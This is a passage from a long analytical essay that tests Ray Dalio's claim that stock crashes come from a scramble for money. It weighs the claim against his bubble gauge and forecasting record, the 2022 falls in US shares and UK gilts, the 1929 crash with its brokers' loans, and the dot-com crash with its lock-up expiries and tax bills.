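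High share prices could explain this pattern more simply, because they raise the ratio and lower later returns. Share prices divided by profits or GDP would therefore give a similar chart. Dalio has a reasonable case that returns will be poor, but the charts can't show that a shortage of money would be the cause.

His forecast seems to have become gloomier since. Oninvest reported that in June 2026 he expected shares to return −5% to −10% after inflation over the next five to ten years, and that he called the range highly uncertain. If he meant the total return, the loss is about 1% a year, close to what his charts implied. Shares would lose 40% to 65% of their real value in a decade if he meant the return each year.

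None of this helps with timing. Ward writes that his own measure is "of no use for short-term timing", because gaps can take many years to close. The S&P 500 stood at about 6,540 when Dalio published his essay. By around 7 October 2026 it had risen 19%, to 7,807, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ray Dalio's Warning* (2026).

### Dalio's bubble gauge

Dalio has a separate tool for judging whether a market is in a bubble. Bridgewater's *Stock Market Bubble?*, which he wrote in February 2021, lists its six ingredients:

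1. how high prices are by traditional measures
2. whether prices assume conditions that cannot last
3. how many new buyers have arrived
4. how optimistic investors are
5. how much of the buying relies on debt
6. how far buyers have committed themselves in advance, for example by building factories or stockpiles

Bridgewater combines these into a percentile, with the peaks of 1929 and 2000 at 100, and keeps the exact formula secret. The ingredients don't include the amount of money in the economy. Debt is the only one closely tied to forced selling, so a high reading doesn't by itself mean that owners are about to run short of cash.

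| Date | Reading for the American market | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 77 | Shares rose for most of another year |
| January 2022 | 70 | Shares fell about 25% by October |
| Spring 2022 | 40 | Shares kept falling until October |
| Early 2024 | 52 | Shares rose strongly |
| November 2025 | about 80 | The S&P 500 was 19% higher by early October 2026 |

The gauge did better with groups of shares. In *The Popping of the Bubble Stocks*, Dalio (2022) reported that his basket of "bubble stocks", mostly young technology companies, had lost about a third of its value in a year while the S&P 500 was roughly flat. In an early 2024 commentary that GuruFocus republished, he judged that neither the market nor its seven biggest technology companies were in a full bubble, and investors who stayed invested did well.

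Dalio's gauge is much less useful for the whole market. It had risen above the reading of 77 at least 14 times since 1920, according to ForexLive's *Dalio gauge shows equity markets frothy but not in a bubble*, but there have been far fewer than 14 great crashes. Dalio calls timing the market with the gauge "precarious" and finds it better at predicting which shares will do well over the next three to five years.

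In June 2026, Dalio said the market was "close to – not at" the levels of 2000 and 1929, which puts it somewhere between 80 and 100.

### Dalio's record with crash warnings

Dalio's record is mixed. In August 1971, when President Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold, Dalio was a young clerk on the New York Stock Exchange and expected shares to fall, but they rose. He tells the story in Bridgewater's *Ray Dalio and GMO's Jeremy Grantham on How They're Seeing the World* (2022), and adds that shares had also risen when President Roosevelt devalued the dollar in 1933. In 1982 he predicted a depression after Mexico defaulted on its debts. Instead, American shares began a long rise that August, and Dalio lost so much money that he had to lay off all his staff.

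Dalio's best call was the financial crisis of 2008. In Economic Principles' *Paradigm Shifts*, he writes that Bridgewater had studied the debts behind the crash of 1929–32 and recognised the same danger. This is his own account, but Bridgewater's main fund did make money in 2008 while most investors lost heavily. He did not foresee the crash of early 2020. That January he told investors that "cash is trash", and a few weeks later the pandemic sent American shares down by a third.

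In 2025 Dalio worried about "something worse than a recession" if the government handled tariffs and debt badly. The economy kept growing. By May 2026, according to Financial News (2026), he was warning that the American stock market would reach a tipping point within two years as interest costs rose. That warning has a deadline, so it is easier to judge than most of his others. Because those are often conditional or undated, nobody can work out a fair success rate.

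### Money can be created in a panic

Dalio's argument would be stronger if the amount of money were fixed. In Wallstreetcn's translation of the essay, he writes that credit is easy to create but that only central banks can create money. That is true of notes and of the deposits that banks hold at the central bank, but most of what people use as money is ordinary bank deposits, which commercial banks create. When a bank lends $100,000, it adds that amount to the borrower's account without reducing any other customer's balance.

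Between June 2025 and June 2026, the American monetary base shrank by about $260 billion while M2 grew by $1.2 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve.

Money can also change hands faster. Teaching slides from the Bank of England quote the economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, who wrote in 1963 that the link between money and the rest of the economy "is far from simple or mechanical".

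In a panic, though, commercial banks tend to make things worse. They make fewer new loans, and borrowers who repay old ones destroy deposits just when everyone wants more of them. Here Dalio has a point, and what happens next depends heavily on the central bank, which has two ways to help:

- It can lend. An owner who needs $1 million by Friday can borrow it, usually through her bank, and the bank can borrow from the central bank against good collateral. She then has no need to sell.
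- It can buy. If the central bank buys $1 million of bonds from a pension fund, the fund's bank account grows by $1 million of new money. The fund has its cash, and the price of the bonds has not had to fall far enough to attract a private buyer.

The Federal Reserve's purchases during the pandemic helped raise the monetary base from about $3.5 trillion in early 2020 to a peak of $6.4 trillion in December 2021 (Trading Economics). M2 grew by about a quarter in a year.

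But a central bank has to be willing to create more money. If inflation is high, it may be trying to slow the growth of money when investors need more of it. Money Moves Markets' *A “monetarist” perspective on current equity markets* attributed part of 2026's faster money growth to the Federal Reserve expanding its holdings again. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, wants to reverse that expansion.

### American shares in 2022

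Rising interest rates are Dalio's main trigger, and 2022 was a good test. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from almost zero in March to just over 3% by the end of September. Lichtenberg notes that the S&P 500 fell roughly 25% from January to October.

That fall could have come from higher borrowing costs, which create the need for cash that Dalio describes. It could also have come from competition with higher-yielding bonds, which doesn't require anyone to be short of money.

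Competition from bonds can lower share prices a lot on its own. Suppose investors expect a share to be worth $200 in ten years and to pay no dividends before then. If they want a return of 5% a year, they will pay about $123 for it today. If bond yields rise and they want 7%, they will pay about $102, which is 17% less. For a share that they expect to be worth $200 in two years, the same change lowers the price by less than 4%. Shares in companies whose profits lie far in the future should therefore fall most. They did in 2022, when the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell by about 35%.

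Forced selling by people with margin loans seems to have been much less important. American margin debt fell by roughly $250 billion between December 2021 and October 2022, or about 0.5% of the value of the stock market. If borrowers had repaid all of that by selling shares, a price multiplier of 5 would mean they lowered prices by about 2.5%, a tenth of the actual fall. Higher rates were also slow to affect other borrowers, since most American homeowners have fixed-rate mortgages and many large companies had issued long-term bonds when rates were low. Fears of a recession probably explain some of the rest of the fall.

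Dalio was right that higher rates could bring down an expensive market, but most of the fall doesn't look like the result of investors rushing to raise cash. It also didn't lead to a slump like the one after 1929. Unemployment stayed low, the big banks stayed solvent, and by January 2024 the S&P 500 was setting records again while the Federal Reserve's rate was above 5%.

Grantham told Fortune that the launch of ChatGPT reversed the decline in shares by making investors excited about AI. If so, a change in expectations about profits ended the fall, which counts against Dalio's claim that such changes matter little. However, shares reached their low in mid-October and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so the launch cannot explain the first part of the recovery. Money Moves Markets explains the recovery in a way closer to Dalio's thinking. It argues that people still had more money than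 they wanted after the pandemic and spent some of it on shares and other assets even as rates rose.

### The British bond crisis

Britain had a real scramble for cash in September 2022, in the market for government bonds, known as gilts. On 23 September, Liz Truss's government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Investors sold gilts, and the yield on thirty-year gilts rose from under 4% to about 5% within days. When a bond's yield rises, its price falls, and the prices of long-term bonds fall the most.

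Many pension funds owned gilts through a strategy called liability-driven investment, which uses borrowing and derivatives so that a fund's assets rise and fall with the cost of its future pensions. A fund might put up £30 million, borrow £70 million and buy £100 million of gilts. If gilts fall by 20%, it has £80 million of bonds and still owes £70 million. Its lenders want more collateral within days, and if the fund has no spare cash, it must sell gilts. When many funds sell at once, they start a loss spiral.

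Most of these pension funds were not becoming insolvent. Higher yields had reduced the estimated cost of their future pensions by more than they had reduced the value of their assets, so many were better funded than before. But they couldn't turn their wealth into money fast enough. This is an unusually clear example of Dalio's distinction, although gilts were hardly a bubble.

On 28 September the Bank of England offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-term gilts a day for thirteen working days, or £65 billion in all. It later raised the daily limit but bought only £19.3 billion. The thirty-year yield fell by about a percentage point on the day of the announcement. The government had not yet withdrawn its tax cuts, so investors had little new reason to think more highly of British debt. The rebound in prices is strong evidence that forced selling had pushed them too low.

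Bank of England researchers later estimated that forced selling accounted for at least half of the fall in gilt prices. The rest presumably reflected investors' views of the government's plans and of future interest rates. So even in this case, investors changed their minds first, and the need for cash then made the fall much bigger.

### What a rescue costs

Dalio acknowledges that central banks can create money, and his essay describes several occasions when they did. He argues that the owners still lose, because the currency weakens. After Roosevelt's government broke the dollar's link to gold in 1933, the price of gold rose by about 70%. Dollar prices of shares also recovered, but each dollar bought less gold.

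He thinks investors overlook this loss because they count their wealth in dollars. A weak currency makes returns "look stronger than they really are", he wrote in his review of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The dollar fell 10% that year, and gold beat the S&P 500 by 47 percentage points. If the index returned about 17%, an investor who measured her shares in gold lost nearly 30%. But most people use their wealth to buy goods and services, not gold. American consumer prices rose by only about 3% in 2025, so her shares could buy considerably more at the end of the year than at the start.

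The weaker-currency argument also changes the prediction. In Dalio's account of a crash, share prices fall because borrowers must sell them to raise dollars. If the central bank supplies the dollars, borrowers can keep their shares, and inflation makes their debts easier to repay. People who hold cash and bonds lose instead, including savers who never bought an AI stock. Preparing for that outcome requires different assets from preparing for a crash, which helps explain why Dalio recommends gold and distrusts cash.

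How much harm a rescue does depends on its size and on whether the central bank later takes the money back. American inflation reached 9% in June 2022, after the Federal Reserve's huge purchases during the pandemic, though economists disagree about how much the extra money contributed. The Bank of England's purchases that autumn were small and brief. The pound had fallen to a record low against the dollar two days before they began, and it rose over the following weeks. By mid-January 2023 the Bank had sold all the gilts it had bought.

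## The 1929 crash and shares bought with borrowed money

Dalio's main example is the United States between 1927 and 1933, which he calls one of the more extreme cases. According to Wallstreetcn's translation of his essay, investors had to sell once their debt payments exceeded the income from their shares. If a need for cash can bring down a stock market, it should have done so in 1929, when lenders could demand billions of dollars back within hours.

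### How brokers' loans worked

An investor in the 1920s could buy a share by paying part of the price, called the margin, and borrowing the rest from his broker. Brokers rarely had enough money to make all these loans themselves, so they took out "brokers' loans" from banks and other lenders, using their customers' shares as collateral.

Suppose a customer bought $100 of shares with $25 of his own money and $75 borrowed from the broker. *Was There a Bubble in the 1929 Stock Market?* (Rappoport and White, 1991) reports that in 1926 banks wanted $125 of collateral for every $100 they lent to a broker. The broker could therefore borrow $80 against the customer's shares, more than the $75 he had lent the customer.

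Historians disagree about how much of a share's price buyers put down. Richardson, Komai and colleagues, in *Stock Market Crash of 1929*, give 10% as typical. Rappoport and White estimate 20% to 25% in the mid-1920s, rising to perhaps 40% or 50% by 1929. *The Stock Market Crash*, by the economist Irving Fisher (1930), quotes a New York banker who said that lenders had demanded 40% to 100% in the months before the crash. The higher figures are probably more accurate for 1929, since they fit contemporary reports in the financial press.

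After mid-1928, more than 90% of brokers' loans were call loans, which the lender could end on any day. By custom, the lender had to ask for repayment before 12:15 p.m., and the broker repaid the loan that afternoon. The broker normally borrowed the money from another lender, so repayment demands caused trouble only when many lenders wanted their money back at the same time.

Brokers' loans grew from $4.4 billion at the start of 1928 to $8.5 billion on 1 October 1929. In the 1920s, loans to buy shares often exceeded 10% of the value of all shares on the New York Stock Exchange, according to the Boston Fed's *Is Margin Lending Marginal?* (2001). By the autumn of 1929 more than half of the money came from lenders other than banks, mainly American companies, foreigners and rich individuals.

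The rate on call loans reached 20% in the spring of 1929. *The Work of the Stock Exchange*, a guide to the exchange from shortly after the crash, describes how high rates drew in more lenders and made the total lent grow faster. In September the rate was still 8% to 9%. Shares yielded only about 3.9% in dividends that year, according to Eugene White (2004) in *Bubbles and Busts*. A buyer who had borrowed $60 against a $100 share at 8% owed $4.80 a year in interest and received $3.90 in dividends. He could profit only if the price rose, much as Dalio describes.

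### From the rate rises to the October sales

The Federal Reserve wanted to stop credit from flowing into the stock market, but its officials disagreed about how. During 1928 the Fed raised the discount rate, the interest rate it charged banks, from 3.5% to 5%. In February 1929 the Federal Reserve Board in Washington told its regional banks to limit "speculative loans". The New York Fed thought it impossible to control what banks did with credit and wanted a higher discount rate instead. The Board refused eleven such requests before it agreed to 6% in August.

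White writes that banks in the Federal Reserve system stopped increasing their loans to brokers after the February warning, but companies and foreigners lent more. Fisher called these new loans "bootleg" loans. The Board could influence the banks, and the banks could borrow from the Federal Reserve in an emergency. Its policy had replaced them with lenders who had no duty to keep lending.

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, peaked at 381 on 3 September 1929, six times its level eight years earlier. In mid-October, Fisher told an audience that share prices had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau". On 23 October the Dow closed at 306, a fifth below its peak.

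A fall of that size used up most of the margin of anyone who had bought at the peak with 25% down. Brokers made margin calls and sold the shares of customers who could not pay. Some customers complained that brokers had sold their shares before the margin ran out or before they had time to respond. On Thursday 24 October investors traded more than 12 million shares. The Dow fell by nearly 13% the following Monday and nearly 12% on Tuesday, when trading reached 16.4 million shares. A buyer who still had a 25% margin on Saturday lost almost all of it in those two days.

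Lenders were leaving too. *The Work of the Stock Exchange* gives the changes in brokers' loans for the week from 23 to 30 October:

| Lender | Change in loans |
|---|---|
| Companies, foreigners, individuals and other non-bank lenders | −$1,381 million |
| Banks outside New York | −$707 million |
| New York banks | +$993 million |
| Total | −$1,095 million |

New York banks thus replaced nearly half of the money that other lenders withdrew. When a company called in a loan of $1 million, the broker could repay it by borrowing the same amount from a New York bank, without anyone having to sell shares. The company then left the money on deposit, often in New York as well. The Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve Bulletin* (1929) reported that deposits at New York banks grew by $1.5 billion that week.

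Banks had to hold reserves against these new deposits. The New York Fed supplied the reserves by lending $150 million more to banks and buying $150 million of government securities. It also cut its discount rate to 5%, effective 1 November. The interest rate on call loans, which usually shot up in a panic, stayed between 5% and 6%. The Board in Washington censured the New York Fed for acting on its own, but most historians now think the New York Fed was right.

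Very few brokers failed in 1929. Rappoport and White put the failure rate among exchange members at 0.16% that year, below the average of 0.27% for the previous seven years. Borrowers took the losses, and almost all their lenders were repaid.

### Who needed the cash, and who bought

The investors who faced margin calls fit Dalio's account exactly, because they had to sell shares by a deadline to raise cash. The lenders who called in their loans fit it less well. A company that withdrew $5 million from the call market in late October may have had bills to pay, but more probably it no longer trusted the collateral. Foreign lenders could also earn more at home after the Bank of England raised its interest rate in September. Much of the need for cash therefore began with lenders who had changed their minds about the risk.

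Historians know less about the buyers. The best-known are a group of bankers who tried to restore confidence on 24 October by publicly buying large blocks of shares. Their agent, Richard Whitney, bid $205 on the trading floor for shares in U.S. Steel. The price had fallen to $150 by mid-November and to little more than $20 in 1932. The bankers had plenty of money, but they could not keep prices up while so many others were selling.

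### Whether margin debt caused the crash

The order of events suggests that margin debt did not start the fall. Share prices declined through most of September, but brokers' loans kept growing, partly because brokers borrowed to carry newly issued shares. If margin calls had set off the decline, the loans should have started shrinking with it. The new shares are a more likely cause. American companies issued $4.4 billion of common stock in 1929, compared with $500 million to $600 million a year in the mid-1920s, and Dalio counts a growing supply of shares among his triggers.

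Interest rates don't fully explain the crash either. The discount rate had been at 5% for a year while shares rose, the interest rate on call loans was falling when the crash came, and no rate rise in October forced anyone to sell. Tight money may have hurt weaker companies first, though, because White's index that gives small companies the same weight as large ones had peaked in February 1929.

Once prices were falling, margin debt made the fall much worse. Brokers' loans shrank by $2.4 billion in October, according to the exchange. Shares on the exchange were worth about $87 billion at the start of the month, so if borrowers had repaid everything by selling shares, they would have sold 2.8% of the market. With Gabaix and Koijen's multiplier of 5, those sales would lower prices by about 14%, compared with an actual fall in market value of about 18%. With a multiplier of 2, they would explain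 less than a third of the fall. These estimates are on the high side, because some borrowers repaid from savings and some of the loans had paid for bonds. The multipliers also come from modern data.

The market was probably fragile enough for a loss spiral. If loans equalled 10% of the market's value and the typical borrower owed 60% of the value of their shares, borrowers owned about 17% of the market. By the earlier arithmetic, each round of forced sales becomes bigger than the last once borrowers own more than 13%. Many borrowers had bought years before and were far from their limits, which would have slowed the spiral. Lenders also helped to stop it by easing their terms. The bank J. P. Morgan cut the margin it required from 40% to 25% after the crash.

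Prices then partly recovered, as expected after forced selling. The Dow fell to a low of 199 on 13 November, 48% below its peak, then climbed to 294 by April 1930, regaining about half of its loss. Lower interest rates and hopes for the economy may also have raised prices, so the recovery doesn't show how much of the fall came from forced selling.

### What lenders charged before October

Rappoport and White found signs that lenders expected trouble long before the crash. Interest rates on brokers' loans normally moved closely with rates on bankers' acceptances, a safe kind of short-term trade credit, but from late 1927 brokers had to pay noticeably more. Share prices were no more volatile than before, and lenders were asking for larger margins, which should have made the loans safer. Rappoport and White concluded that lenders feared a bubble might burst and leave them with collateral worth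 less than the loans.

Rappoport and White also estimated how likely lenders thought a crash was. In their model, lenders saw a 2.5% chance each quarter that the bubble would burst and a given borrower would then fail to meet a margin call. Since such failures were rare, Rappoport and White doubt that lenders expected borrowers to miss more than 5% of margin calls after a crash. That implies lenders saw at least a 50% chance of the bubble bursting in any one quarter. The method is rough, though, since the monthly version of the model gives at least 9% a month, or about 25% a quarter.

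Stone, Liu and Santoni (1995), in *In Search of Stock Market Bubbles*, object that the whole case depends on one interpretation of the difference in interest rates. The Federal Reserve's campaign could also explain the difference. If banks were under pressure not to lend to brokers, brokers had to offer higher interest to attract loans from companies and foreigners, even if nobody expected a crash. One of Fisher's correspondents similarly blamed tight money for the high rates.

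*Anticipating the Stock Market Crash of 1929* found that seats on the exchange, which gave their owners the right to trade there, lost about 20% in the months before the crash relative to what rising prices and trading volumes would predict. Brokers, at least, seem to have been worried. That makes it harder to separate the need for cash from a change in expectations, since the people closest to the market may have changed their minds first.

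### Profits and the fall to 1932

There was only a little bad news about the economy before October. The Federal Reserve Board's seasonally adjusted index of industrial production had slipped since midsummer, mainly because carmakers were buying less steel. Contracts to build homes were at their lowest since 1924. Yet industrial output in the first nine months of 1929 was 11% higher than a year earlier, and carmakers had already produced more cars than in all of 1928.

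None of this could justify a fall of 23% in two days, and that supports Dalio's argument. But shares were expensive enough for a small doubt about future profits to matter. The historian Barrie Wigmore, whose work White reviews, put the average price at the peak at 30 times 1929 earnings, up from between 10 and 20 times before the boom. Another study in White's review found that a price of about 20 times earnings made sense if profits grew by 8.9% a year for ten years. An investor who expected that growth in August might reasonably have stopped expecting it in October. Some economists, including McGrattan and Prescott (2001) in *The Stock Market Crash of 1929*, side with Fisher and think that prices were not too high.

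Profits matter far more in the long decline that followed. The Dow fell to 41 in July 1932, 89% below its peak, and did not return to its 1929 high until November 1954. By White's figures, earnings per share fell by two-thirds between 1929 and 1932 after adjusting for inflation, and dividends fell by a third. In his annual data, which miss the September peak, share prices were higher relative to current profits in 1932 than in 1929.

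Margin debt can't explain much of this second fall. By the end of 1929, brokers' loans were down to about $4 billion, less than half their peak. The Dow, then at 248, went on to lose another 83%. Most of the borrowers who would get margin calls had already had them, but company profits kept shrinking for years.

Dalio would say that the crash caused the slump that destroyed those profits. If so, the need for cash led to the fall in profits, and his account could still explain the whole decline.

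### From the crash to the Depression

The crash hurt the economy. Richardson and colleagues describe how frightened families put off buying cars and other expensive goods, and companies such as Ford cut production and sent workers home. The economist Christina Romer found that share prices affected spending on such goods the most. But a recession had begun in the summer of 1929, before the crash, and by the autumn of 1930 a recovery seemed close.

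Then banks began to fail. Depositors who feared for their savings asked for cash, and banks that had lent the money to farmers and shopkeepers could not get it back in time. Nearly 10,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, according to Time's *A Brief History of the Federal Reserve Bank*. In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Friedman and Schwartz argue that these failures turned a recession into the Great Depression. Failed banks wiped out deposits, and surviving banks lent less to protect themselves. The amount of money fell by about a third between 1929 and 1933, and the Federal Reserve did not create enough to replace it.

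In 1983 Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, proposed a second way that bank failures could deepen the slump, beyond the loss of money. Local bankers know which of their customers can be trusted to repay. When a bank fails, that knowledge is lost, and a sound business may be unable to borrow elsewhere at a reasonable rate.

Money could be tight even though interest rates dropped sharply after the crash, because falling prices raised the real cost of borrowing. The Federal Reserve Board's annual report for 1930 calls it a year "of low rates for money", with call loans at around 2% in its second half. But consumer prices fell by about 6% that year. A business that borrowed at 4% had to repay dollars worth more than the ones it had received, so its real cost was roughly 10%. In October 1931, with the economy still shrinking, the New York Fed raised its discount rate from 1.5%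 to 3.5% to stop gold from leaving the country.

The crash of October 1987 was about as fast and as large as the first fall in 1929. Brokers again had to lend heavily to customers with margin calls, and the Federal Reserve again supplied banks with reserves. No depression followed, so even a crash with forced selling doesn't have to lead to one. The Dow was back at its old peak by July 1989, while the same length of time after its 1929 peak, it was still 64% below that peak.

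Most economic historians reject the idea that margin calls led directly to the Depression, and some, such as Allan Meltzer, treat the crash as only a symptom of the downturn. Dalio's distinction between wealth and money applies better to the bank failures than to the stock market. A depositor in 1931 held a bank's promise to pay money, which she thought of as money itself. When enough depositors wanted cash on the same day, the bank had to sell loans and bonds for whatever it could get, and sometimes that was too little to repay everyone. Dalio makes the same point about bank runs in his essay.

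### Margin rules and deposit insurance since then

In 1934 Congress gave the Federal Reserve the power to set margins. Since 1974 buyers who borrow from a broker have had to put up at least half the price of the shares themselves. Brokers must also demand more cash if a buyer's own stake later falls below 25% of the shares' value, and many do so sooner.

These rules would have made only a limited difference in 1929. Many lenders were already asking for margins of 40% or 50% by then, and their customers still had to sell. A larger margin gives the borrower more time, but he can still be forced to sell if prices fall by half. The rules also don't cover some ways of betting with borrowed money, such as certain derivatives.

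The amount of margin debt has changed more. The Boston Fed put it at only 1% to 2% of the value of American shares in 2001, compared with more than 10% in the 1920s, and by the earlier calculation it was still below 2% when Dalio published his essay. Forced sales by people with margin loans should therefore move the whole market much less than in 1929, although they could still sharply lower the prices of a few popular stocks.

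Deposit insurance removed much of the reason for ordinary savers to join a bank run. Congress introduced it in 1933 and in 2008 raised the limit to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. Businesses often keep far more than that in one account. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank, many of them technology companies with large uninsured deposits, withdrew $42 billion in a single day. The bank failed the next morning, and within three days the government had guaranteed all its deposits.

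## New shares, insider sales and tax bills in the dot-com crash

By the late 1990s, when American investors bid up the shares of young internet companies, margin loans were small relative to the whole market. The dot-com crash that followed is a good test of two other triggers on Dalio's list, taxes and a growing supply of shares. In early 2000, the founders and staff of hundreds of these companies became free to sell their shares, and large tax bills on 1999 gains were about to fall due.

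### The rise and fall of the Nasdaq

The Nasdaq Composite, an index of the exchange where most internet companies listed, rose 86% in 1999. It peaked at 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000 and bottomed at 1,114.11 on 9 October 2002 (Associated Press, 2013), a fall of 78%. The S&P 500 lost 44% over the same period. Goldman Sachs gives the more familiar figure of 77% for the Nasdaq's fall, measured to a slightly higher close on 4 October.

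Internet shares fell much faster. A portfolio with equal amounts in every internet stock lost 58% between 10 March and 17 April 2000, including a 15% fall on Friday 14 April, according to Schultz (2006) in *Downward Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares*. The companies' market value fell by almost $700 billion in those five weeks.

The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate six times, from 4.75% in June 1999 to 6.5% in May 2000, according to its table of *Open Market Operations*. This fits Dalio's account only loosely. Higher rates may have helped to end the boom, but four of the six rises came before the peak, and the Nasdaq nearly doubled while they were happening. The Fed started cutting in January 2001 and had the rate down to 1.75% by December, yet the Nasdaq lost about half its value between the first cut and the bottom.

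### How few shares the public could buy

An internet company usually sold less than a fifth of its shares when it went public. The median in Schultz's sample of 456 companies was 18.2%. Founders, staff and venture capitalists (investors who fund young companies) kept the rest. They had agreed not to sell during a set period, called a lock-up, which lasted six months in about 90% of listings.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares and sells 18 million of them to the public. If buyers bid the price up to $50, the company's market value is $5 billion, though the public owns shares worth only $900 million. When the lock-up expires, insiders may sell another 82 million shares, more than four times as many as the public already owns.

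The public owned only a small part of these companies and traded it quickly. Before the peak, about 3% of an average internet company's shares changed hands every day, or roughly 15% of the shares that were free to trade. Schultz estimates that the typical buyer sold after seven trading days.

Investors who thought the prices were absurd had trouble betting against them. Selling short means borrowing a share, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less, but most shares were locked up, so there were few to borrow. As a result, optimists set the price.

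### The case that lock-up expiries burst the bubble

Ofek and Richardson, in *DotCom Mania*, argue that this arrangement kept internet shares expensive and that its end caused their prices to fall. They studied the lock-ups of 305 internet companies that listed between January 1998 and April 2000. They compared each share with an index of internet stocks so that a fall across the sector would not be mistaken for an effect of the lock-up.

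The average share did 4.1% worse than the index in the five days ending with the expiry, and lost another 3.3% in the next ten trading days. Investors could look up the expiry date months in advance, so they learned nothing new about the company just because the date arrived. The fall is therefore good evidence that extra shares can lower a price, although the amount insiders sold may have surprised some investors.

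Ofek and Richardson also report a long-run effect of about a third, but this finding needs more caution. The shares beat the index by 0.23% a day in the six months before expiry and by 0.01% a day in the six months after. Ofek and Richardson attribute the difference to the end of the lock-up. It comes to 26% over six months, or 35% including the days around the expiry. But for most of the six months after expiry, the shares kept pace with other internet stocks, and new listings might lose their early momentum for other reasons. The difference also disappeared once the crash began.

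Expiring lock-ups had released almost $300 billion of shares across the sector by the summer of 2000. Insiders sold steadily, at an average of $7.6 million per company in the month after expiry and $8 million three months later. The companies were issuing new shares as well, and the total reaching the public grew fastest in March and April 2000. Ofek and Richardson think there were no longer enough optimists to buy all the shares. Prices stopped rising, and the people who had bought only because prices were rising then left the market.

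Even if Ofek and Richardson are right, the selling they describe was not forced. An insider with $10 million in one risky company has good reasons to sell some of it, but no deadline. They assume that she sells because she is less optimistic about the company than the public is. In their account, pessimists can finally trade, which is closer to a change in the market's opinion than to a need for cash.

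### The case against

If lockup expiries caused the crash, shares in companies whose insiders still couldn't sell should have fallen least. Schultz tested this by dividing the internet stocks in his sample into three groups.

| Lock-up | Return, 13 March to 17 April 2000 |
|---|---|
| Still in force | −61.4% |
| Expiring at about that time | −60.8% |
| Expired at least three months earlier | −54.1% |

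The stocks with a fixed supply did slightly worse than the others. This could still fit the supply theory if internet stocks were close substitutes, so that extra shares in one company lowered the price of all of them. Schultz checked this by comparing the whole sector's returns with the number of lock-ups expiring at the time. On the estimate most favourable to the supply theory, expiries explain about 13 percentage points of the 58% fall. Estimates from before the crash give 7 points at most. He found no sign that new share offerings lowered the sector's returns.

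Schultz attributes about 42 points to the fall in the overall market, since internet stocks typically moved about two and a half times as much as the market. This does not explain why the market fell. Investors might also have sold stocks whose lockups had not yet expired because they expected the extra supply, but then prices should not have kept dropping around the expiry dates.

The timing of lock-up expiries also doesn't match the market's peak. Griffin, Harris and colleagues found in *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* that expiries had risen sharply as early as August 1999, seven months before the peak, and were slowly declining by March 2000. They also found that about 40% of technology companies' lock-ups had expired more than three months before the company's own shares peaked, and another 29% expired more than three months after.

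New shares probably held prices down somewhat. By Schultz's count, internet companies sold $53.6 billion of stock between April 1999 and April 2000, or about 4% of the sector's value in March 2000. With a price multiplier between 1 and 5, that would lower prices by 4% to 20% if nothing else changed. But the sales were spread over thirteen months, and prices soared during most of them.

### Who sold and who bought

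Griffin and colleagues used the Nasdaq's confidential clearing records, which identify the brokers on both sides of each trade, to work out which kinds of investors were selling. They found that institutions sold 0.87% of the technology sector's market value between 8 March and the end of April. Most groups of individual investors, especially the customers of discount brokers, were net buyers as prices dropped.

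The institutions do not seem to have needed the money. Savers withdrew almost nothing from mutual funds in those weeks, so fund managers were not selling to pay them. Griffin and colleagues think that many institutions had knowingly invested in a bubble and sold when they saw others selling. Institutions had also made 64% of the active purchases of technology stocks while prices were rising.

They also sold little. Technology stocks fell by about 37% between 9 March and 28 April, but with a multiplier of 5, net sales of 0.87% would lower prices by only about 4%. Although the records leave out some trades, the gap is so wide that most of the fall must have happened without much net selling between these groups, which fits a shared loss of confidence among investors.

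### Companies that were running out of money

The internet companies themselves needed cash. Willoughby's *Burning Up*, a cover story in the financial weekly Barron's on 20 March 2000, reported a survey of 207 of them by the firm Pegasus Research International. Pegasus estimated that 51 would run out of cash within twelve months, based on each company's cash at the end of 1999 and the assumption that it would keep earning and spending at the same rate. The online grocer Peapod had $3 million left after investors backed out of a $120 million deal. The toy seller eToys had enough cash for eleven months, and its shares had risen from $20 to more than $80 and then fallen to less than $12.

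Several companies denied that they were in trouble, as The Register's *Dotcoms deny they are running out of cash* (2000) reported. InternetNews' *Net Stocks Take Dive* quoted a better objection from the analyst Henry Blodget, that many of the companies had raised more money since the accounts Pegasus used. Amazon was on the list with ten months of cash but had since borrowed $690 million, which Willoughby estimated would last it another 21 months.

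Most of the others hoped to sell more shares. In the first eleven weeks of 2000, 38 listed internet companies held further share offerings worth $16 billion. Much of the money went to insiders, who were selling their own shares in the same offerings. Insiders supplied at least a quarter of the shares in two-thirds of the deals, compared with about one in four deals in other industries. HomeStore.com, a property website with little more than a year's cash at the end of 1999, announced a $900 million offering in which insiders took more than half the proceeds.

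The cash shortage did not start the crash, since the Nasdaq had peaked ten days before the article appeared. A fund manager told Barron's that a company's rate of spending would matter only once its share price "comes unglued", and by June that had happened. Willoughby's follow-up, *Up In Smoke*, reported that internet stocks had lost half of their $1.4 trillion peak value. Companies had withdrawn or postponed 14 further offerings, and 66 were within a year of running out of cash. That autumn, *Internet Companies Rapidly Consuming Cash* (Olavsrud, 2000) reported that only 14 of 339 companies had stopped burning cash in the second quarter.

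This scramble for cash differed from the one Dalio describes, in which owners sell shares to pay bills and the company carries on as before. A company that loses money may have to close if it can't sell new shares, and its shareholders would then never get the profits they were waiting for. So for these companies, a shortage of money was also a good reason to expect less profit.

Investors could see it within months, while Dalio thinks they need years to judge an investment. eToys filed for bankruptcy in March 2001.

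### Tax on gains that disappeared

Many technology workers received part of their pay in stock options, which let them buy their employer's shares at a fixed price. With one common type, the incentive stock option, an employee owed no ordinary income tax until she sold the shares. But the United States also has an alternative minimum tax (AMT), a second calculation that removes many tax breaks so that people with high incomes can't avoid tax altogether. Under the AMT, her paper gain counted as income as soon as she exercised the option, meaning she bought the shares.

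CNNMoney's *Downside of stock options* (2000) gives the example of an employee who exercises 200 options at $5 when the shares are worth $60. She spends $1,000 and has a paper gain of $11,000. Ignoring exemptions, the alternative minimum tax, at its lower rate of 26%, adds $2,860 to her tax bill. If the shares have dropped to $10 by the time she pays, selling all 200 shares raises only $2,000.

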